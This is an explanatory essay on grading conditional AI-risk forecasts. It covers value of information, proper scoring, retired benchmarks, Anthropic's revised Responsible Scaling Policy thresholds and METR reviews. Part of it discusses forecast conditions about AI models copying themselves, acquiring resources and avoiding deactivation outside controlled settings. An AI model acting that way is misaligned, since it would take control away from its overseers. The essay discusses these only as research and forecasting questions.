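Since a joint score doesn't discourage uninformative conditions, the grader needs another way to judge the choice of condition. McCaslin and colleagues use the value of information, which measures how much a person should expect an indicator's result to change their forecast of a larger outcome, U.

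The calculation starts with the size of a change in belief. If someone's probability moves from q to p, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the move:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the number of log-score points that a person who now believes p would expect to lose by still reporting q. The value of information averages it over the indicator's two possible results:

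VOI = P(X) × D(P(U|X), P(U)) + (1 − P(X)) × D(P(U|not X), P(U))

The most valuable indicator possible would settle U completely. Its value is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

maximum = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

Dividing VOI by this maximum gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the indicator should remove on average.

Suppose someone gives U a probability of 0.10, which makes the maximum 0.325. They are considering two indicators:

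| | Moderate indicator | Dramatic indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of firing | 20% | 0.1% |
| Probability of U if it fires | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Probability of U if it stays silent | 0.05 | 0.099 |
| Value from firing | 0.2 × 0.154 = 0.031 | 0.001 × 2.22 = 0.0022 |
| Value from silence | 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.013 | Almost 0 |
| Share of the maximum | 14% | 0.7% |

The dramatic indicator would change the person's mind almost completely if it occurred, but it is about 20 times less informative than the moderate one because it almost certainly won't occur. Even if its occurrence made U certain, it would reach only about 0.7% of the maximum. The moderate indicator gets 30% of its value from the possibility that it doesn't occur.

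If U is harm, the evaluator's finding would remove about 27% of Ana's uncertainty and 11% of Ben's. Ben thinks a finding would be more alarming than Ana does, but he expects to learn less because he doubts the evaluator will make one.

Adding VOI to a forecaster's score as a bonus would encourage cheating. Suppose the forecaster who wrote the dramatic indicator thinks it has a 0.1% chance of firing but reports 5%, and lowers his probability of U after silence to match. The reported VOI rises by about 0.12 points, while his two false numbers worsen his joint score by only about 0.06 points, so he gains by lying. The grader should instead use VOI before forecasting starts, to decide which conditions are worth including, and should calculate it from the estimates of people who have no stake in the choice.

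### The conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews with experts would produce more informative indicators than forecasting platforms do. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees had to consider each event they named as a sign of extinction risk at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event on their list had occurred. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

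Eight superforecasters, all skeptical of AI risk, first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions from the interviews. The researchers then chose a smaller set for more careful forecasts, at roughly 20 minutes per question. They ended up with 13 interview questions and compared them with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. Among those due to resolve from 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The highest score, 6.3% of the maximum, went to a question on whether AI would unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050 without an effective global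 response. The best platform question scored 0.28%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms, whose users choose questions that interest them for their own sake. The small sample is a bigger problem. The question about AI systems keeping people from voting, traveling or using their money averaged 3.55% of the maximum, but without one person's answer of 25%, the average would be about 0.5%. Removing that answer would also lower the average for all the 2030 interview questions from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still well above the platform questions' 0.1%. The general result therefore looks more reliable than the ranking of individual interview questions, none of which differed from each other by a statistically significant amount.

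The ratings also depend on who gives them. The skeptical superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average, and a group of concerned experts put it at 17%. For those experts, the most informative question was whether the world would still lack a capable AI system with good evidence of alignment by 2070. That question scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters.

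VOI measures how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they will or should. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same people again once the 2030 questions resolve. They also note that many of the forecasters struggled at first to give conditional probabilities consistent with their other answers.

The interviewers applied the 10% rule but never asked people for the actual probability of each event. In an appendix, the researchers say they should have. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over milder, more likely ones, and the researchers suspect that their technique encouraged this. Question writers sometimes loosened the criteria afterwards to make an event more probable. The superforecasters still gave the event in the question about a million deaths only a 6% chance.

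A minimum probability is a crude filter because a condition has to be relevant to the outcome as well as reasonably likely to occur. The superforecasters gave a 35% chance that AI would be buying over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own by 2030, but that question scored only 0.02% of the maximum because the answer would hardly have changed their view of the risk of extinction.

### Why silence must count

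Before the deadline, a forecaster's probability of U is an average of what it would be after each result:

P(U) = P(X) × P(U|X) + (1 − P(X)) × P(U|not X)

If one of the two conditional probabilities is above the average, the other must be below it. An indicator that would raise someone's belief by firing must therefore lower it by staying silent. The size of the fall follows from the same equation:

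fall after silence = P(X) / (1 − P(X)) × rise after firing

If the moderate indicator fires, the probability of U rises by 0.20, so if it doesn't fire, the probability must fall by 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. If the dramatic indicator doesn't fire, the probability falls by less than 0.001.

Someone can be right that an indicator would have been hugely important, and that its absence means nothing, only if they thought it was very unlikely to appear. In that case it was a poor indicator, and they should have said so when they proposed it.

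Ana's overall probability of harm was 0.22, and Ben's was 0.117. Once the deadline passes without a finding, and before anyone knows whether harm will follow, both should lower their probabilities to 0.10. If Ana still says 0.22, she needs to point to other news that has made harm more likely.

A proper score also penalises people who ignore this rule. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of U at 0.10, the probability that the indicator fires at 0.20, and the probability of U at 0.30 if it fires and 0.10 if it doesn't. These numbers can't all be right, since the last three imply 0.14 for U. If the forecaster had said 0.12, 0.196, 0.28 and 0.08 instead, the total Brier score would have been better by about 0.0008 in all four possible outcomes.

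*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) shows that for any inconsistent set of ordinary probability forecasts, some consistent set gets a better score whatever happens. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) describes the corresponding test for if-then forecasts.

The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study treated an indicator's failure to occur as evidence. Seven of them considered all 16 combinations of results for four indicators, with deadlines of 2030 and 2050. Their average estimate of extinction risk started at 0.94%. It would be 10.7 times as high if all four indicators occurred, and would fall to roughly 0.3% if none did.

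An indicator's firing can be good news, so its failure to fire isn't always reassuring. One reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why experts thought extinction would be more likely if an AI system seized administrative control, when this might push governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the concerned participants in its adversarial collaboration expected to become less worried after a series of deadly warning shots. For someone with that view, the absence of warning shots is bad news. Forecasters should therefore state both conditional probabilities in advance, because otherwise they can call any result a confirmation.

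### Counting how often indicators fire

One silent indicator can't show that a forecaster overstated its chance of firing, because any chance above zero looks too high once the indicator has stayed silent. Tichy makes a similar point about supermarket sales. If a shop looks only at products that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast above zero will seem too high, even if the forecasts were perfect.

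His remedy is to group cases by the forecast instead of the result. A grader can collect all the indicators to which someone gave a 20% chance and count how many fired. If they are independent and the 20% is right, the chance that all n stay silent is 0.8ⁿ:

| Indicators, each with a 20% chance | Expected number that fire | Chance that all stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 33% |
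| 10 | 2 | 11% |
| 20 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 30 | 6 | 0.1% |

If ten indicators never appear, the grader has some reason for suspicion. After 30, the grader can be confident that the forecaster's probabilities were too high or that the indicators weren't independent.

When the conditions have different probabilities, the grader adds the probabilities to get the expected number of conditions that occur, and multiplies the probabilities of each not occurring to get the chance that none does. For the eight questions about 2030 that the superforecasters rated in detail, their average probabilities add up to 2.55, so two or three of the conditions should occur. If the questions were independent, the chance that none would occur is about 4%. The concerned experts rated seven of the eight, and their probabilities add up to 2.94, compared with 2.37 for the superforecasters on the same seven. Counting how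 many conditions occur would hardly distinguish the two groups, because they disagreed much more about extinction than about how many of these conditions would occur.

The test's main weakness is that it assumes the indicators are independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress stalls and no indicator fires, and that otherwise each indicator independently has a 40% chance of firing. Each then has a 20% chance overall, but the probability that none of ten fires is about 50%, rather than the 11% that independence would imply. With 30 indicators it is still about 50%. The grader can reduce the problem by choosing indicators that depend on different causes, or by asking forecasters in advance how many they expect to fire and how likely it is that none will. Someone who gives each of 30 indicators a 20% chance, and also a 50% chance that none fires, has made a consistent forecast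 that the grader can score.

Failing the test shows that the forecaster overstated P(X), but it doesn't test the forecasts of what would follow X. A forecaster who honestly gives each of 30 indicators a 0.1% chance will also pass easily, since 97% of the time none of them will occur. Only a check on the value of information would show how little anyone could learn from those indicators.

### Tripwires for catastrophe

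People who worry about AI may object that a rare warning sign can be the most important one to watch, just as a household keeps a smoke alarm although it expects no fire this year. They may worry that penalising unlikely conditions would discourage people from naming the signs of an approaching catastrophe.

VOI doesn't penalise rarity as such. The superforecaster whose answer scored 25% of the maximum gave the indicator only a 0.5% chance of firing, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it fired. The indicator therefore accounted for 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, or half of the superforecaster's total estimated risk, yet the 10% rule would have excluded it. By contrast, the dramatic indicator in the earlier example accounts for only about 1% of the risk of U. A rare indicator can be very informative about an equally rare catastrophe if it would often fire before the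 catastrophe.

The objection is right that learning isn't the only reason to watch for something. Suppose an indicator has a 0.1% chance of firing, and a prompt response would then cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 99% to 49%. Watching for it is worth about 0.001 × 0.5 × $10 trillion = $5 billion, even if it would remove less than 1% of anyone's uncertainty. A much more informative indicator would have none of this kind of value if nobody could act on it.

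But a government can have good reason to pay for monitoring a condition without crediting the forecaster when the condition never occurs. It should also want independent estimates of what it would mean if the condition did occur, because the forecaster has almost no incentive to get that estimate right.

By Ben's own numbers, his 2% condition would be a poor tripwire. He gives harm a probability of 0.117, and the finding would come first in only 0.019 of that, or about 16%. In the rest, harm would occur with no finding at all. For Ana, who gave the finding a 20% chance, it would come first in 64% of the cases where harm occurs.

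## What if an indicator is never allowed to fire?

An indicator's failure to fire is evidence only if it could have fired. Sometimes it couldn't, because someone had rewritten its criteria, ended the measurement or declined to give a ruling.

Take the moderate indicator again, with a catastrophe as the larger outcome. It had a 20% chance of firing, which would raise the probability of the catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.30, while silence would lower it to 0.05. But suppose that in half the cases where the indicator would have fired, someone quietly prevents it. The chance of silence is then 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the estimate should fall only to

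(0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30) / 0.9 = 0.078

If people can see the interference, it may even be bad news. Suppose the organization that runs the indicator retires it in 60% of the cases where it would have fired and in 10% of the others. A retired indicator would then have had a 60% chance of firing, so the estimate should rise to 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. A grader who recorded the retirement as an ordinary case of the indicator not firing would expect the estimate to fall.

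### Rewriting the threshold

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has published a detailed record of changes to its indicators in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The policy, first published in 2023, names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. It makes pledges, not forecasts, but forecasters can use its capability thresholds as conditions.

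Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. The company had concluded that capabilities at the original threshold didn't require those safeguards. A 2023 forecast of what would follow when a model passed the threshold was now based on a condition that no longer triggered them.

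Anthropic has also repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research and development (R&D), which is meant to mark when AI dramatically speeds up AI progress. The February 2026 wording referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company chose the pace of progress. In July it ruled out another reading, in which steady or slowing progress would meet the threshold if it were still much faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

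The April choice makes a large difference. In the policy's example of a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress in one year would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If AI doubles only the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year and the combined gain is 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81 with the same growth in computing power, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast as normal. Two forecasters could therefore use the same sentence as their condition but mean very different events.

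### When the company rules on itself

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which need the board's approval.

Their judgment mattered in 2026, when the R&D threshold was a close call. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it called exceeding a factor of two "plausible", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by July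 15. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in a US securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the company can meet the policy's threshold either with a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or with a doubling in the pace of progress that the company can "observe or expect".

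Zinner gives a good reason for counting expectations. Benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend may act too late. For a grader, though, a small difference in wording now decides whether a forecast gets a score:

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Anthropic rules by July 31, 2026, that it has met the threshold | Did not fire |
| Anthropic rules by December 31, 2026, that it has met the threshold | Fired on November 10 |
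| METR rules that Anthropic had met the threshold by July 15, 2026 | No firm ruling, only "plausible" |
| Anthropic reports by December 31, 2026, that it has observed the doubling in current models | Had not fired by the November 10 filing |

A company that decides for itself whether an indicator has fired may have reasons to delay. Once Anthropic decides that a model has crossed this threshold, for example, its policy requires an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on that model. A company may also have reasons to hurry, because a claim of rapid progress can impress investors. A grader can't tell which motive was stronger, so a forecast that depends on the company's decision is partly a forecast of the company's behavior.

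### When the measure ends

Other indicators disappear because their measure stops working. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix problems in real software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

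Those are good reasons to stop using a benchmark, and the two faults affect a forecast in opposite ways. If the tests for 8% of the problems reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 92%, and a condition set at 95% could never fire legitimately. Leaked problems can make a condition fire too easily, since a model may reach 80% by using memorized answers.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's best task-based tests of AI research have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk, but stronger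 models are available by the time such studies finish.

In 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to prespecified tests because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That year it also reported replacing the placeholder tasks its policy had named for measuring autonomy. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that the old wording could be read as requiring a change to the policy first. The company thought the new tests were better, and they may well have been, but a forecaster who had named the old tasks could no longer expect a result from them.

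### Acting without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against model theft and the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards. Its policy required ASL-3 unless the company had established that a model was far enough below the threshold for needing them. The policy also allowed the company to apply stricter safeguards than it was sure were necessary.

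Anthropic explained that acting early let it develop and test the protections before it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company had started preparing because upcoming models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold. Anthropic promised to keep testing Opus 4, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it found that the model had not reached the threshold.

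The discussion under *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* takes up critics' charge that Anthropic had changed an initial commitment. One commenter asks how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one the company treats as if it had, and whether that difference means Anthropic technically kept its word. The policy's changelog does record that in March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying the requirement would add unnecessary complexity.

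The precaution is hard to fault, since the company adopted burdensome safeguards that it might not have needed. The commenter's question still matters for grading, because the May announcement meets the condition "Anthropic activates ASL-3" but not the condition "Anthropic finds that a model has passed the threshold".

A grader can't simply substitute one condition for the other. Suppose a company activates safeguards for ten models, of which four have really passed a threshold. A forecaster correctly says that a model past the threshold has a 30% chance of causing a specified harm if it has no special safeguards. The safeguards cut that to 10%, and the other six models each have a 1% chance. The average chance of harm after activation is

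0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.046

Scored against those ten models, the forecaster's 0.30 would look like wild exaggeration, although it was exactly right for the case it described.

Anthropic reported a related problem when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It said its preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed them. It took precautions anyway, and found that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

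The same problem could arise with other companies' frameworks. Anthropic describes those that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted soon after its own as "broadly similar", and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with such frameworks. Anyone who bases a forecast's condition on one of them should specify whether a precautionary response meets the condition. Counting every precaution as a finding of danger would be a mistake, because companies might then hesitate to take precautions.

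### Keeping the original wording

The simplest protection is to copy the full text of the condition into the forecast, with its date and version number, because a linked page can change.

Anthropic makes this fairly easy. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on December 2, lists earlier versions of the policy, several with a marked-up comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on thresholds that changed since the previous report. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps former goals in their original words, with the date Anthropic set each one and its target date. One goal from February 2026 was for Anthropic, by January 1, 2027, to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The company recorded it as completed on October 6. Anthropic graded itself, but outsiders can compare the result with the original goal.

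An archive also lets a grader check how someone described a change. On its policy page, Anthropic said the April 2026 revisions were minor and didn't significantly change the substance. In the changelog, it gave mostly the same description but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the R&D threshold. Outside reviewers can also keep earlier versions available. METR published both its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated one, and recommended that readers use the original.

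A grader who has the old text can judge a revised indicator by its original wording. Suppose AI progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2018 to 2024, rose to 1.5 in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, and reached 2.2 in 2026 because AI was doing much of the research. The 2026 pace is more than double the 2018–2024 pace. But the current policy also requires double the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, and 2.2 is only 47% above 1.5. A forecaster who had used the February wording could therefore claim that the condition had fired, even though it wouldn't under the current wording.

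This rule can penalize forecasters for correcting a bad metric, because they are still graded on the old baseline even if they agree the new one is better. Grading both forecasts fixes this. The original forecast runs to its deadline, and the revised one starts a separate record on the day of the revision. A forecaster who gave the old condition a probability of 0.6 and the new one 0.3 is scored on both. Correcting the metric then can't erase a bad forecast, and readers can give more weight to the better question.

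A grader can't apply the threshold's original wording if nobody collects the evidence. After October 2024, Anthropic no longer had to apply stricter safeguards when a model passed its old autonomy threshold, so it had less reason to determine whether any model had passed it. If published test results don't show this either, the grader has to void the forecast.

### Choosing a default

A forecast can also specify what happens if its measure ends. The choice matters because people often retire a test when models are close to beating it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that models would reach 90% on some test by the deadline. The test's maintainers will retire it first in half of those cases, and in a tenth of the cases where models wouldn't reach 90%. The forecaster's best report for the condition depends on the default:

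| If the test ends early, the condition counts as | Best report |
|---|---|
| Not met | 0.30 |
| Void | 0.45 |
| Met | 0.64 |
| Whatever an accurate successor test shows | 0.60 |

Counting the condition as not met gives the worst answer, even though it looks cautious. It would penalize forecasters who expected rapid progress because the maintainers admitted that models had outgrown the test. Voiding also favors forecasts of slow progress, since the tests that survive tend to be those that models haven't beaten. Counting the condition as met gives a result close to the forecaster's real belief of 0.60, but only because of the numbers chosen here. It also lets whoever controls the test trigger the condition by closing the test.

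A successor test is best if the forecaster names it in advance and someone can match its scores to the old ones. A successor to SWE-bench Verified would need to exclude leaked problems and accept correct solutions. Without a good successor, voiding is the safest choice because the grader avoids inventing a result, though a forecaster who was right about fast progress loses the credit.

The default should also cover the case where the resolver never rules. A forecast about Opus 4 could have included a rule that if Anthropic made no finding within six months, a named outside group would decide. If that group couldn't decide either, the grader would void the forecast.

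### Naming an outside resolver

An outside resolver removes the most obvious conflict of interest but still depends on the company for evidence. Anthropic provided extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered.

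Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. A resolver whose ruling the company can veto isn't fully independent, even if the company never uses the veto. If the company might block unfavorable rulings, the absence of a published ruling that an indicator fired is weaker evidence that it didn't.

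METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, finds that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. But the conclusion could still be true even if the argument for it was inadequate, so a grader couldn't treat the review as a finding that a model had crossed a threshold. Whoever writes the forecast has to ask the resolver to rule on the condition itself by a fixed date, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

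Even a resolver with good access might not have changed the result in July 2026. The 1.97 was just below two, and most of the researchers leaned toward "not crossed". By November, some had changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her comment came the day before Anthropic's own announcement. Mowshowitz also gives METR's estimate of the speed-up as about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, two honest resolvers could easily disagree.

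The resolver shouldn't treat secrecy as guilt, since a company may have good security reasons for withholding data. But a company shouldn't be able to prevent a ruling by keeping its data secret. The best arrangement is for the resolver to see all the evidence and publish a verdict that the company can't edit, even if some of the reasons stay private. Readers then have to trust the resolver, but that is better than trusting the company being judged.

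### Counting withdrawals

Forecasters can block their own indicators too. Suppose someone gives each of 30 indicators a 70% chance of firing, and 12 fire. The average Brier score across all 30 is 0.33. But suppose that shortly before the deadlines, the forecaster withdraws 12 of the 18 indicators that haven't fired, calling them "no longer meaningful". Then 12 of the remaining 18 have fired, or 67%, so the forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated, and the average score improves to 0.22.

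The grader should keep the withdrawn forecasts and score them on their original terms, which restores the 0.33. If nobody can resolve them any longer, the record should state that the forecaster withdrew 12 of 30 and give the dates and reasons.

Counting every withdrawal as a miss would be too harsh. Suppose a forecaster gives an indicator a 70% chance, then learns that the test behind it is broken and the result is now a coin toss. Leaving the forecast in place has an expected Brier score of 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29, while withdrawing it would score 0.49. The forecaster would therefore score better by keeping quiet about the broken test, which a scoring rule shouldn't encourage.

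The timing of a withdrawal helps show whether it was honest. A forecaster who dropped a SWE-bench Verified condition on the day of OpenAI's announcement, with months to go and a replacement ready, was probably correcting an error. Someone who dropped it a week before the deadline, with scores well short of the target, probably wasn't. If the forecaster gave a probability for each date, the grader can also score the dates up to the withdrawal, as with an indicator that hasn't fired yet. But that is fair only if the forecaster didn't time the withdrawal to avoid a bad result.

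A grader shouldn't count a developer's change as a withdrawal by the forecaster, or assume that every such change is an evasion. GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. A rule that punished all revisions would encourage companies to leave bad thresholds in place.

Forecasters can allow for such changes when they estimate the chance that a condition will fire as written. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A forecaster who uses one of its thresholds as a condition with a two-year deadline should expect the wording to change before the deadline, and give a separate probability that the company will rewrite or drop the threshold before reaching it.

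## What grades would real AI signpost forecasts receive?

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work out together which evidence would change their minds, produced some of the most carefully specified if-then forecasts about AI. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in a 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and an article on the work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

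Eleven people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The other two, and all the concerned participants, were specialists. The median skeptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

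The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly due to resolve by 2030. They turned 33 of these into questions that took about ten minutes to forecast, and wrote four more detailed questions that took about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was "yes".

Each group's most informative crux due by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk to 1% if superforecasters came to put it at 5% or more. The median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6% if at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) halved their own estimates. These conditions are easy to check but somewhat circular, because if everyone waits for their peers to change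 their estimates first, nobody will respond to new evidence.

### An evaluator's finding

The crux that would do most to bring the two sides together resembles Ana and Ben's condition. It concerns ARC Evals, the group now called METR, or any project with similar objectives. To resolve "yes", such a project must conclude by December 31, 2030, that state-of-the-art AI models can do three things:

1. devise effective strategies for copying themselves without direct human help;
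2. effectively acquire the resources they need;
3. avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled environment.

The evaluators must demonstrate these abilities in real conditions or a close simulation, and they decide what counts as effective. If they disagree, a panel of experts tries to determine what most of them believe. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or a similar group decide which projects count.

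These criteria are much better than those of most AI forecasts, and they allowed for ARC Evals' change of name. But they don't cover the case where an evaluator calls the three abilities "plausible", as METR did with Anthropic's research threshold.

The median answers were:

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it comes | 25% | 1% |
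| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 22.78% | 0.10% |

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the numbers in the last row from each participant's other answers, using the rule that the overall probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones. Everyone therefore passes the coherence check that Emil failed. The group medians can still fail it, since they may come from different people. Combining the concerned group's medians gives 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 22.78% = 23.3%, not the 25% the group started with.

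The participants also disagreed about whether a finding should raise or lower their forecasts, which the medians don't show. One concerned participant would add ten percentage points, because a finding would mean that dangerous AI was closer. Another would be a little less worried, because it would show that evaluators were doing their job. A third thought the two effects might cancel out.

A grader should therefore use each person's own numbers. A concerned participant, called Yael in the report, gave catastrophe a 22.9% chance overall, 30.5% if the finding came and 19.4% if it didn't. The corresponding figures for a skeptic called Blake were 0.20%, 0.22% and 0.196%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that resolving the crux should narrow the gap between Yael and Blake from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. A finding would widen the gap, because Yael would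 become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected narrowing comes from the likelier case, in which there is no finding and Yael's estimate falls. A grader who treated the absence of a finding as uninformative would therefore miss the main reason for asking about this crux.

### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

The crux about an evaluator's finding has four years left. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's research threshold don't settle it, because they concern how much AI speeds up research, not whether models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. Unless a qualifying evaluator concludes that models can do all three, the grader should leave the question pending.

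Suppose 2030 ends without a finding. Voiding would cancel the forecasts of catastrophe after a finding, including the skeptics' 1%. A joint score would also cover the forecasts of the finding itself, giving the concerned group's 25% a Brier score of 0.0625 and the skeptics' 1% a score of 0.0001. Despite that gap, the absence of a finding would be only 1.3 times as likely under the skeptics' forecast as under the concerned group's (0.99 / 0.75), while a finding would be 25 times as likely under the concerned group's forecast.

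The condition in another crux seems to have been met already. The crux is whether, by 2030, an AI system will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and mathematicians have had a proof of it, made with AI, since November 2026. Under the criteria, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy has to decide whether the key pieces of the proof came from an AI system, so a grader should wait for that ruling. If the panel says yes, the skeptics' median forecast of 20% will get a Brier score of 0.64, which is better than the 0.81 for the concerned group's 10%.

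Such a ruling wouldn't show that the skeptics were right about catastrophe. Their median estimate was 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it didn't, so they already expected that a solution would barely change the risk. It also wouldn't test the concerned group's forecast of what would follow, because that forecast runs to 2100.

Counting the cruxes that resolve "yes" should be more useful here than in the conditional-trees study, where the two groups expected similar numbers. The medians for the 33 quick questions add up to about 8.3 expected "yes" answers for the concerned group and 3.6 for the skeptics. Ten "yes" answers would make the skeptics' forecasts look too low, while two would make the concerned group's look too high. But many of the questions overlap. Two involve AI causing mass deaths or enormous damage, and several involve AI seeking power, so one trend could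 decide many of them. Others depend on surveys or expert panels in 2030, and if nobody organizes these, the grader will have to void those questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues don't settle how much a good record in 2030 should increase trust in a group's estimate for 2100. Such a record is probably weaker evidence than it seems. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They differ mainly over how soon AI will far surpass people, whether it will develop dangerous goals, and how well society will respond. A record of forecasting AI capabilities tests their views on the first question more than on the other two.

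### A condition that fired early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. OpenAI's o3 model met that condition years ahead of most forecasts.

The grader can already score forecasts of when the condition would occur. A forecaster who gave it a 5% chance of occurring by April 2025 would get a Brier score of 0.90. The forecast of what follows is not void, but it is harder to grade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the study, says the 1.5% assumes AI achieves the result in the first quarter of 2026. Accepting the earlier result is more sensible, since models available in 2026 could do at least as well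 as o3, though a very strict resolver might want a test from that quarter.

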